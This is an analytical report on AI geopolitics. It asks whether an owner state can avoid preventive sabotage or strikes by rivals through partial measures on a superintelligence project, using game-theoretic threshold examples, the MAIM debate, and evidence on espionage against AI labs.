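# Why Downsizing, Isolating or Moving a Sensitive Project May Not Reassure Rivals

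## What it means to reassure a rival about a sensitive project

A state that fears what another state is building may attack the project before the builders finish. The attack can be quiet, such as a computer intrusion that spoils months of work, or open, such as an air strike. Nuclear weapons programs have long carried this risk. Researchers have recently asked whether building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would carry it too. This report calls the state that runs such a project the owner and the state that fears it the rival.

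An owner that wants to keep its project but also wants a rival to leave it alone might run the project on fewer chips, cut the computers off from outside networks, or move them somewhere that looks less threatening. These are partial measures, because they change the project's size, connections or location but leave it running. In a full shutdown, the owner ends all work on the project and dismantles or powers off what it needs to run. Partial measures appeal to an owner because they let it give up less than a shutdown would. The rival knows this too and may wonder what the owner has kept, which leaves open whether a partial measure would stop an attack.

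### Reassurance, deterrence and the commitment problem

Reassurance means lowering a rival's belief that a project threatens it, far enough that the rival chooses not to attack. Deterrence works through fear of what will follow if the other side acts. Here the two run in opposite directions at the same time: the rival threatens to attack if the project goes on, and the owner tries to persuade the rival that it has no need to. What the rival threatens is a preventive attack, that is, sabotage or a military strike meant to stop the owner from gaining a capability later. (Some writers on AI say "preemptive" for the same thing, though military writers usually keep that word for a blow against an enemy who is about to strike.)

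In the AI case, the rival fears a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might calm that fear. They point out that a foreign government may be unsure whether AI can yield such an advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten that government's survival. Reassurance on the last point alone might keep a rival below the threshold for war. In a hypothetical case, a rival gives even odds to each of the three, assuming the earlier ones hold, and so puts the overall danger at one in eight. If the United States then persuades it that the odds of hostile use are only one in five, the danger falls to one in twenty. Partial measures mostly affect the second judgment, since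 a smaller or slower project should be further from gaining the advantage.

Even a rival that believes what the owner says today has reason to doubt the owner's promises if the owner will later gain by breaking them. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Patell and Guest describe two ways in which AI makes it worse. First, a rival may learn little from the owner's current conduct, and the penalties that now restrain it, about how the owner would behave once AI had made it far stronger. Second, the owner's aims may change, because governments change hands and leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell for the result that a coming shift in power can push states into war even when each has complete information about the other. So a rival could believe that an owner has removed half its chips and still attack because it expects the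 owner to bring them back.

Reassurance also works only if the rival would prefer mutual restraint when it could count on it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that informed and rational states would. It models the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. In its example, two states that both hold back get 10 each and two that both race get 1 each; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for restraint and 1 + p for racing, so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative, and the game concerns racing rather than bombing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so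 reassurance would not help.

### Why AI raises the question now

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces much of the worry to speed. If AI systems take over the work of designing their successors, each generation could speed up the development of the next, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and one state could gain a decisive lead very quickly. AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that this process has arguably begun. States that feared a decisive shift in power have started preventive wars before, and Rendall and colleagues think a rival would be most tempted to do so if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. They also give reasons to doubt that either nuclear-armed leader in AI would take the risk.

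AI capability is also harder to measure than planes and missiles, which analysts can count. Rendall and colleagues expect different governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A rival would therefore find it harder to judge how much an owner gives up by scrapping half a data center than by scrapping half its missiles.

Data centers have also become military targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with drones on March 1, 2026, and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon after. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. These strikes happened during a war, so they were not preventive attacks on AI projects, but they show that states will bomb data centers when they see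 a reason to.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that states would attack a rival's AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt once ran Google; Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the standoff they foresaw Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

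They argue, roughly, that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralize other countries' nuclear forces. Rivals cannot rely on its promise not to do this, so they will treat the project as a threat to their survival. In their view, AI projects are also fairly easy to disrupt, so rivals will sabotage any bid for sole control, and a state that expects this has much less reason to make one.

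The sabotage forms an escalation ladder, with espionage at the bottom because a state has to know what to hit. Covert operations that degrade training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) come next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers. Physical strikes are near the top. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarizing the proposal, notes that their targets could include the energy supply as well as the computers. A rival that starts on the lower rungs can show that it is uneasy and willing to go further before it does anything irreversible.

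In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics of using the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had questioned whether one country could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that fully automated its AI research could turn those months into a gap nobody could close. David Abecassis had argued that this burst of automated research might last only days or weeks, too short for a rival to respond, but they say most projections put it at months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defense against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the coercive act.

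MAIM's defenders also reject the complaint that it lacks the reliable retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on. They say MAIM needs no retaliation, and that the rival can even carry out the sabotage anonymously. The rival disables the project when it looks dangerous, which they compare to US action against Iran's nuclear program. Their reply to Abecassis rests on forecasts of an unprecedented event, and their reply about retaliation leaves open how a nuclear-armed owner would respond to the sabotage.

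Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line for attacks at "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation. A rival that followed their advice would tolerate a good deal of other AI work, so a partial measure that visibly ruled out recursion might satisfy it. But they also warn that an owner who hardens a project against sabotage while dismissing demands for transparency and talks will confirm its rivals' worst suspicions. Disconnecting or relocating a data center can make it harder to attack, so a rival could see either step as hardening even if the owner meant it as reassurance.

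### Sabotage as a policy option

People in Washington's policy world now talk about such attacks. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank there, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. The report assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends better technical means of tracking the inputs to AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first.

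The options Stokes considers look much like the MAIM ladder. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages on sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and on the ability of conventional munitions to destroy data centers. Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In the passages that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reproduces, his final option is missiles and bombs, which carry the most escalation risk. At a public event a week after publication, Stokes said US agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, and this is the intelligence an owner would be trying to shape when reassuring a rival.

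The report recommends planning, though some headlines made it sound like a call to bomb China. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that outsiders might not be able to observe its arrival. The Chinese state press paid little attention to the difference between planning for an attack and calling for one. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* stressed CNAS's closeness to the US government and warned that its ideas could become official policy. Other American analysts would rather make an attack less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter AI-fueled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

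### The claim under test

A pessimist might conclude that an owner who tries partial measures is wasting its time. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Rivals spy widely on projects they fear.
2. Through that spying, a rival will learn that the owner has taken a partial measure.
3. The rival cannot confirm that the measure removed the threat.
4. The owner can undo the measure later.
5. Therefore, a rival will believe only a full shutdown.

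Few would dispute premise 1. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, and they describe security at most AI labs as lax. Premise 2 is less certain. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, since outsiders can monitor its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. But their argument is about detecting a large project. A rival needs much more detailed information to detect that the owner has shrunk or disconnected one, and it may not have that information.

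The sharpest disagreement is over premise 3, whether the rival could confirm that the threat has gone. Hendrycks and Khoja see early promise in checks on chip locations and in AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian AI and the wider economy, conditions that they say have allowed verification to work in the past. This expectation is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's report that most frontier AI companies are themselves planning for recursion. If so, the feared activity would take place inside commercial firms, alongside ordinary products.

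Premise 4 is true of almost any step an owner could take, so the dispute is over breakout time, which is how long the owner would need to go from its present limited state to the feared capability. A rival that needs a month to notice a reversal and respond can accept a breakout time of two years but not one of two days. The disagreement between Abecassis and his critics over the speed of recursion is partly about how long breakout would take.

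Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on three further assumptions. The first is that a rival insists on confirmation, whereas Patell and Guest think a rival might hold off from attacking with much less than that. The second is that full shutdown avoids the doubts that undermine partial measures. But an owner can restart what it has switched off, and it may have chips, sites or materials that it has not declared and the rival has not found. The third is that the rival is ready to attack, which *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes, calling the basic threat in MAIM not credible.

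If the pessimist is right, MAIM is also less likely to deter. Rehman and colleagues object that halting AI development would hurt an owner about as much as an attack, since the owner loses the program either way. An owner whose only believable concession is shutdown therefore has little to lose by pressing on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still push such an owner toward less risky methods of development. That reply holds only if the rival would settle for less than shutdown.

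## How a rival decides whether to attack a project it cannot fully see

A rival will accept something short of a shutdown if it expects to lose less by tolerating the project than by attacking it. Because it cannot see everything inside the project, it has to base that comparison on a probability. The small model below uses invented numbers for a hypothetical rival to show which quantities matter.

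### A threshold for attack

Suppose a rival sees a 0.30 chance that a project is threatening, meaning that the owner would use it to win a decisive strategic advantage and exploit it. If the project is threatening and nobody stops it, the rival will lose 100 units. If the rival attacks, it loses 20 units whether or not the project is threatening, and if it is, the attack has a 0.8 chance of preventing the 100-unit loss.

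The rival assigns probability p to the project being threatening. If it does nothing, it expects to lose 100p. If it attacks, it loses 20 for certain, and a threatening project still has a 0.2 chance of surviving, so it expects to lose 20 + 20p. Attacking has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.25. More generally, the threshold is the certain loss from attacking divided by the product of the attack's chance of success and the loss it would avert. At p = 0.30, the rival expects to lose 30 by doing nothing and 26 by attacking, so it attacks, even though it thinks the project is more than twice as likely to be harmless as threatening.

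Now suppose the owner offers a partial measure, such as scrapping some of its chips. Suppose also that every harmless owner would take this step, and so would 90% of threatening owners, because they could reverse it later or make do with what they kept. Out of 1,000 owners, 300 are threatening and 700 are harmless. All 700 harmless owners and 270 of the threatening ones take the step, so 270 of the 970 who take it are threatening. The rival's estimated probability that the owner is threatening falls from 0.30 to 0.278, which is still above the 0.25 threshold, so the rival attacks.

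The measure fails here because it deters only 30 of the 300 threatening owners. To bring the rival's belief down to the threshold, it would have to deter about 67 of them while every harmless owner still accepted it. The size of the sacrifice matters only insofar as it deters threatening owners more than harmless ones. If both can bear a large cut equally easily, the rival learns nothing from it. But only threatening owners refuse the measure in this example, so an owner may need to accept it to avoid being identified as a threat, even though accepting it does little to reassure the rival.

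A small increase in the cost of attacking, from 20 to 23, raises the threshold to 0.2875. The rival would still attack at its original belief of 0.30 but not at 0.278, so the same partial measure now prevents the attack.

Suppose next that the rival demands a full shutdown, and that 5% of threatening owners and 50% of harmless ones would agree. Harmless owners might refuse because they earn money from the project or need it against another enemy. Of the 1,000 owners, 15 threatening and 350 harmless ones accept, so the rival's estimate of the probability that an accepting owner is threatening falls to 0.04. The other 285 threatening and 350 harmless owners refuse, which raises the estimate for them to 0.45. If the rival attacks everyone who refuses, more than half of the owners it hits will be harmless.

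An owner might also refuse the shutdown and offer the partial measure instead. If 90% of the remaining threatening owners and all the remaining harmless ones do this, the rival's belief that the owner is threatening is 0.42. At a cost of 23, the partial measure no longer prevents an attack, because the rival has also learned that the owner refused a shutdown.

| What the owner does | Rival's belief that the project is threatening | If an attack costs 20 (threshold 0.25) | If an attack costs 23 (threshold 0.2875) |
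|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | Attack | Attack |
| Takes the partial measure | 0.278 | Attack | No attack |
| Accepts full shutdown | 0.04 | No attack | No attack |
| Refuses full shutdown | 0.45 | Attack | Attack |
| Refuses full shutdown but takes the partial measure | 0.42 | Attack | Attack |

Shutdown works best in this example, but that depends on how much the rival fears the project as well as on how much the owner gives up. If the rival expected to lose more than about 610 from a threatening project, instead of 100, it would attack even if it put the probability that the project was threatening at only 0.04.

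### When the owner can arm in secret

The example takes the rival's belief as given. In reality, an owner chooses whether to arm, knowing that the rival may attack. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro modeled that choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014), an article prompted by the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the owner spends resources on arming now but becomes stronger only after a delay, which gives the rival time to attack. The rival will want to attack only if the coming shift in power is large compared with what it would lose by attacking. Debs and Monteiro use this condition to explain why the United States invaded Iraq but not North Korea. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons program, but its conventional forces could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies.

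Suppose first that the rival can see perfectly whether the owner is arming. It threatens to attack as soon as arming begins, and the owner believes the threat because the rival would gain by carrying it out. The owner does not arm, because it would pay for a capability it would never get to use. The rival sees that the owner is not arming and has no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro find that peace always holds in this case, however large the potential shift in power.

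When the owner can arm in secret, a rival that trusted it completely would never attack, so the owner could arm safely. But if the rival were certain that the owner was arming, it would attack, and an owner that foresaw this would not arm. Because neither expectation can last, both sides act somewhat unpredictably. The owner sometimes arms, and the rival sometimes attacks without proof, so some attacks hit an owner that has not armed.

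The more effective attacks are, the more likely they are to hit an owner that is not arming. In a simplified version of the game using the earlier numbers, the rival's threshold is 0.25, so the owner arms a quarter of the time, just often enough to leave the rival undecided. Three in four attacks without proof are then mistakes. If attacks always succeeded, the threshold would fall to 0.20, owners would arm only a fifth of the time, and four in five such attacks would be mistakes. If attacks worked only half the time, the threshold would be 0.40 and three in five would be mistakes. Highly effective attacks deter most owners who might have armed, but they also make the rival willing to attack on weaker suspicion.

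In this model, an owner's ability to reassure a rival depends on how well the rival can see any later attempt to arm. Shrinking a project would help if it made regrowth easier to spot, but could make an attack more likely if it made the project harder to watch. Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer.

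AI fits the peaceful version of the model less well than nuclear weapons do because AI capability is hard to measure. When a state starts enriching uranium to weapons grade, others can recognize that as a step toward arming, but a rival could count every chip in a data center and still not know whether the owner was arming.

### Lake's objection

Debs and Monteiro describe rational governments that make mistakes because they lack information. David Lake, another political scientist, agreed with them more than he disagreed, but he replied on the blog The Duck of Minerva that their account leaves out much of what went wrong over Iraq. His objections concern misjudgment, and each would change how an owner should use the threshold model.

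Lake writes that practically everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, though Iraq turned out to have none. A rival that is nearly certain needs much stronger evidence to be reassured. If the rival in the example began at 0.95 instead of 0.30, the partial measure would lower its belief only to about 0.945. Even a full shutdown would leave its belief at 0.66, far above the threshold, so the rival would still attack.

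Lake argues that Saddam Hussein did not prove that the programs had stopped because he was also addressing Iran and potential rebels at home, and wanted them to stay unsure. Some harmless owners will therefore refuse to open up or shut down for reasons unrelated to the rival, and a rival that overlooks those reasons will read too much into a refusal. Suppose that only 10% of harmless owners would accept a shutdown, instead of the 50% assumed in the example. A refusal should then raise the rival's belief from 0.30 to only 0.31, but a rival that still assumed 50% would raise it to 0.45.

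Debs and Monteiro had already answered an earlier version of this point. They accept that Saddam may have wanted to keep Iran and others guessing, but they doubt that this was the fundamental cause of the war, because he had been speaking to several audiences for more than a decade before the invasion. They put more weight on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which made American leaders far more sensitive to unlikely disasters. They cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which called for treating low-probability, high-impact threats as if they were certain. In the worked example, a rival would attack at a belief of 1% only if it expected to lose 2,500. If it feared a loss that large, a shutdown that left its belief at 4% would not be enough to prevent an attack.

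Lake's remaining objection is about the cost of war. The administration judged success by whether it removed Saddam and did not count the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. A rival that thinks an attack will cost 20, when it will really cost 40, will attack when its belief exceeds 0.25, although the threshold should be 0.50. The owner therefore has to reassure the rival given what it thinks an attack will cost, even if it is wrong.

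Debs and Monteiro disagree with Lake, but their accounts are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Debs and Monteiro explain why a government might attack without proof, and Lake explains why its estimates might be badly wrong. One war cannot show which problem is more common. But a project's owner takes a risk by assuming that a rival's estimates are well calibrated, because good evidence helps only if the rival is willing to learn from it.

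### Whether rivals would attack at all

Several analysts think the threshold for attacking an AI project is so high that rivals would rarely reach it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress is gradual and offers no obvious moment to strike, so an owner can advance in steps too small to justify a war. An attack might also fail to do lasting damage, because the owner could rebuild a data center or move its training runs elsewhere. Finally, governments see training an AI model as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable, and that attitude would have to change before a rival attacked.

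Wildeford and Delaney's biggest concern is escalation. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even a small risk of escalation can change the rival's decision. If the attack in the example also carried a 2% chance of a war in which the rival lost 1,000, the rival's expected loss from attacking would double to 40 and the threshold would rise to 0.50. The rival would not attack at 0.30, so the owner would not need to offer anything.

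A defender of MAIM replied below the article that rivals could see automated AI research under way and disrupt it, and that governments could refine their red lines over time through official and unofficial talks. This is a fair answer to the worry about gradual progress if outsiders can tell automated research from ordinary AI work, but it does little to reduce the risk of escalation.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the size of the feared loss. Fearon argues that even with AGI, a state could not count on destroying a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can test beforehand, and the opponent could add decoys, hide weapons or find new ways to deliver them. Wealth would not solve the problem either. The United States has a vastly larger economy and arsenal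 than North Korea and still cannot safely invade it. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less to lose from another state's AGI than MAIM assumes. Reducing the loss in the example from 100 to 50 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50.

But the rival's leaders would have to accept that argument. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that their beliefs about AGI drive the decision, whether or not they are true. Belief in AGI may be weaker in Beijing than in Washington. Delaney notes that more of China's influential figures doubt that large language models will scale up to superintelligence. China would also have less need to attack if it were content, as Mueller suggests it might be, to let American firms get to AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them.

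Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), address the question most directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The first three correspond roughly to the loss, the chance of success and the cost in the worked example. The fourth belongs in the example too, because a government that expects to fight eventually gives up less by fighting now.

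According to the study, a rival is most likely to attack when its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that falls behind has time to catch up. These judgments are based on scenarios because there are no past AGI races to draw on.

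Burdette and Demelash also concluded that an attack is relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version RAND published, repeats this conclusion. Although most discussion of MAIM is about a lagging China that fears a leading United States, this finding suggests that the owner of a second-place project may be in more danger of attack than the leader. The CNAS proposal to plan for stopping China's AGI effort fits that pattern. A leader that already had AGI would know from experience how valuable it was, so a follower's talk of harmless uses might not persuade it.

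*Known Unknowns* treats poor information as a cause of attacks, while *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Both can be right, depending on the rival's initial belief. If its threshold for attacking is 0.25, a few ambiguous reports will not raise its belief from 0.10 to that threshold or lower it from 0.30 to below it. American leaders were already above their threshold over Iraq. Most governments are probably below theirs over AI today, given how ordinary large training runs have become. That could change quickly if a government came to believe that a rival had begun an intelligence explosion, and the same RAND commentary warns that a standoff based on MAIM could be highly unstable for this reason.

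The case for calm is also much stronger for open war than for covert sabotage. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because everyone can see how much damage they would do. A rival that expects to avoid blame for a small covert attack has much less to fear. Suppose sabotage would bring the rival a loss of only 4 and have a 0.3 chance of averting the loss of 100. The rival would then choose sabotage over doing nothing at any belief above about 0.13. If it could also choose the original strike, with its loss of 20, it would still prefer sabotage up to a belief of 0.32, and the strike above that. The partial measure, which left belief at 0.278, would not stop the sabotage. Refusing a shutdown, which raised belief to 0.45, would lead the rival to strike instead. Mueller notes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

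### How much reassurance is enough

How much an owner has to do depends on how far the rival's belief in the threat is above its threshold for attacking. If most of the skeptics are right, many rivals are already below the threshold for open attack. The owner then mainly has to avoid alarming them, as it might by refusing an easy step that any harmless owner would take. A modest partial measure may be enough to dissuade a rival just above the threshold, but even a shutdown may not dissuade one that is almost certain of the threat.

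The owner does not know the rival's threshold, though, and a small error in estimating it can matter. In the worked example, raising the cost of an attack from 20 to 23 was enough to make a failed measure succeed. An owner should therefore look for a step that still works if its guess about the rival is somewhat off. A level of belief low enough to prevent a missile strike may also still be too high to prevent sabotage.

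Some steps change both the threshold and the rival's belief. Hardening a data center might cut an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, which would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40. A rival whose belief stayed at 0.30 would then no longer attack. But if the rival took the hardening as a sign of bad intentions and its belief rose to 0.45, it would still attack. Mueller argues more generally that an owner cannot get the full benefits of both protection and vulnerability, since being easy to hit can itself reassure a rival.

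Mueller also cautions that holding back in the AI race may not change foreign governments' impressions much, because they tend to notice the words and actions that fit their existing suspicions. One of his recommendations is that a leading state avoid overselling what AGI could do for its military. This addresses the loss rivals fear without changing the project. He concedes that governments have little influence here compared with companies that make bold claims to attract investment.

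A partial measure can also prevent an attack by giving the rival time. Suppose that a threatening owner would have to reverse the measure before doing any harm, and that the rival has some chance of catching the reversal while an attack would still work as well as it does today. If that chance is 50%, the rival does better to wait whenever its belief that the owner is threatening is below 0.40. The threshold was 0.25 when the rival had to attack at once or never. At a belief of 0.278, a 14% chance of catching the reversal in time is enough to make the rival wait, even though it has learned almost nothing from the measure about the owner's intentions. If the owner has refused a shutdown and the rival's belief is 0.42, the rival needs about a 55% chance to make waiting worthwhile.

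## What spying can establish and what it leaves in doubt

A rival can safely wait only if it can tell when the owner has reversed a partial measure. Without inspectors, it must rely on spying, which ranges from satellite photographs to recruited employees. The pessimist's argument assumes that spying is widespread but cannot confirm that a threat has gone. These assumptions are in tension, because a rival with spies everywhere might be able to see that an owner has really cut back.

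### How far foreign states have got into AI companies

After a year's work and more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab, and that other powers probably have too. They advise assuming that Beijing knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. They also suggest that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies.

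Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and much of the case rests on how easy a break-in would be. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. He said managers left the flaws open for months, but nobody has shown that a spy used them.

RAND researchers published a five-level scale in 2024 for judging how hard it would be to steal an AI model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the techniques used to produce those weights. A lab at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading states, each comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The most capable states can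 run more than 100 of these operations a year. Level 5 might stop a top-priority operation, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The leading labs seem to be at about level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from mid-2026. In December 2026 two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below, according to a summary in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic conceded that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, while OpenAI said it has many layers of protection. A leading state could probably get into either company if it wanted to.

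Publicly confirmed cases are much rarer. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from an online staff forum, but executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). In April 2026 unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* does not attribute that breach to a state.

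Chinese companies have also learned a lot by using American products. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other firms of doing this on a huge scale, likely with their government's awareness. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that China rejects the charge. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it would reveal little about a project that kept its models in-house.

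### The Manhattan Project

The short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the labs are secure, because the most successful spies may go unnoticed for years. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Scientists at Los Alamos lived on site under tight restrictions. Soviet spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees, yet they passed Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material.

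Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. Hall's spying became public in 1995. A wartime list of known spies would have left out both men.

Even with such good sources, the Soviets worried that the FBI might be feeding them false designs. Getting the same design from two spies helped ease this worry, and Soviet scientists laboriously checked what they received. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet program two to three years, though another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks the checking may have used up much of that time.

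A rival can test a stolen bomb design by building the bomb, but it has no comparable way to test a report that the project's owner has no second laboratory. If Fuchs and Hall had both told Moscow that there was no other bomb project, their agreement would have been much weaker evidence than their agreement about the design, because neither man would necessarily have known about another project.

### What spies find easily and what they miss

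Spies most easily find the buildings, purchases and staff that make a large AI project hard to hide. But a rival may see trucks leaving a data center without learning where the chips end up.

Even purchases can stay hidden for a while. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Houston company that used falsified shipping records to get around US export controls. It exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025. Investigators caught this scheme, but nobody knows how many others they missed. Similarly, a rival that uncovers one false shipment learns that someone is hiding chips, but not how many more are hidden.

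Purpose is harder to establish. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for China. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026) reports that he had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. He later applied to a Chinese government talent program, writing that he planned to help the country build world-class computing infrastructure. But in August the judge let the theft convictions stand and overturned the espionage convictions because, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports, the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government.

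Prosecutors had Ding's files, business plans and written application, yet could not prove what he had in mind a year or so earlier. A government deciding whether to attack would not insist on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but its spy agency will often know less about a rival state's leaders than the prosecutors knew about Ding. Future plans are harder still to establish, because no source can report a decision that the leaders have not yet made.

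A rival with the right source can easily steal an algorithm, but may otherwise overlook it. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights are virtually invisible from outside. Such insights can offset partial measures that cut hardware. If an owner scraps half its chips and then finds a technique that makes training ten times more efficient, the remaining chips can do five times as much as the full set did before.

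### Arnold's four observability problems

MAIM depends on states being able to watch one another's progress toward superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they can do so reliably. Each also makes it harder for rivals to believe that a partial measure, such as downsizing a project, is honest.

1. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to count, but they may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, so confirming a cut in chips would settle little.
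2. Progress may come in bursts that outrun the watchers. A report that a project is harmless goes out of date, and a rival that fears a sudden breakthrough may not trust one from last month.
3. Development is spread over many labs, some with several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen labs building frontier models in the United States alone. A source inside one of them may know nothing about the others.
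4. Spying can itself raise tensions, partly because a state can use the same access to monitor a project and to steal from it. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might watch an American lab approach superintelligence, copy what it needed and then quietly sabotage the lab. An owner that fears this has good reason to shut out even spies who might have confirmed its honesty.

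Arnold's main example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release surprised them. DeepSeek seemed to have matched the best American models with far less money and infrastructure, partly through better algorithms, so anyone judging its progress by its data centers would have underestimated it.

R1 is weaker evidence than Arnold suggests that a lab can do without large-scale hardware. The famous training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. The three US agencies also call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models, though most of the American models they list came out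 after R1 and could have helped only with later versions. R1 still supports Arnold's broader point, since outsiders had misjudged the company's inputs as well as its algorithms, even though DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3 the month before R1.

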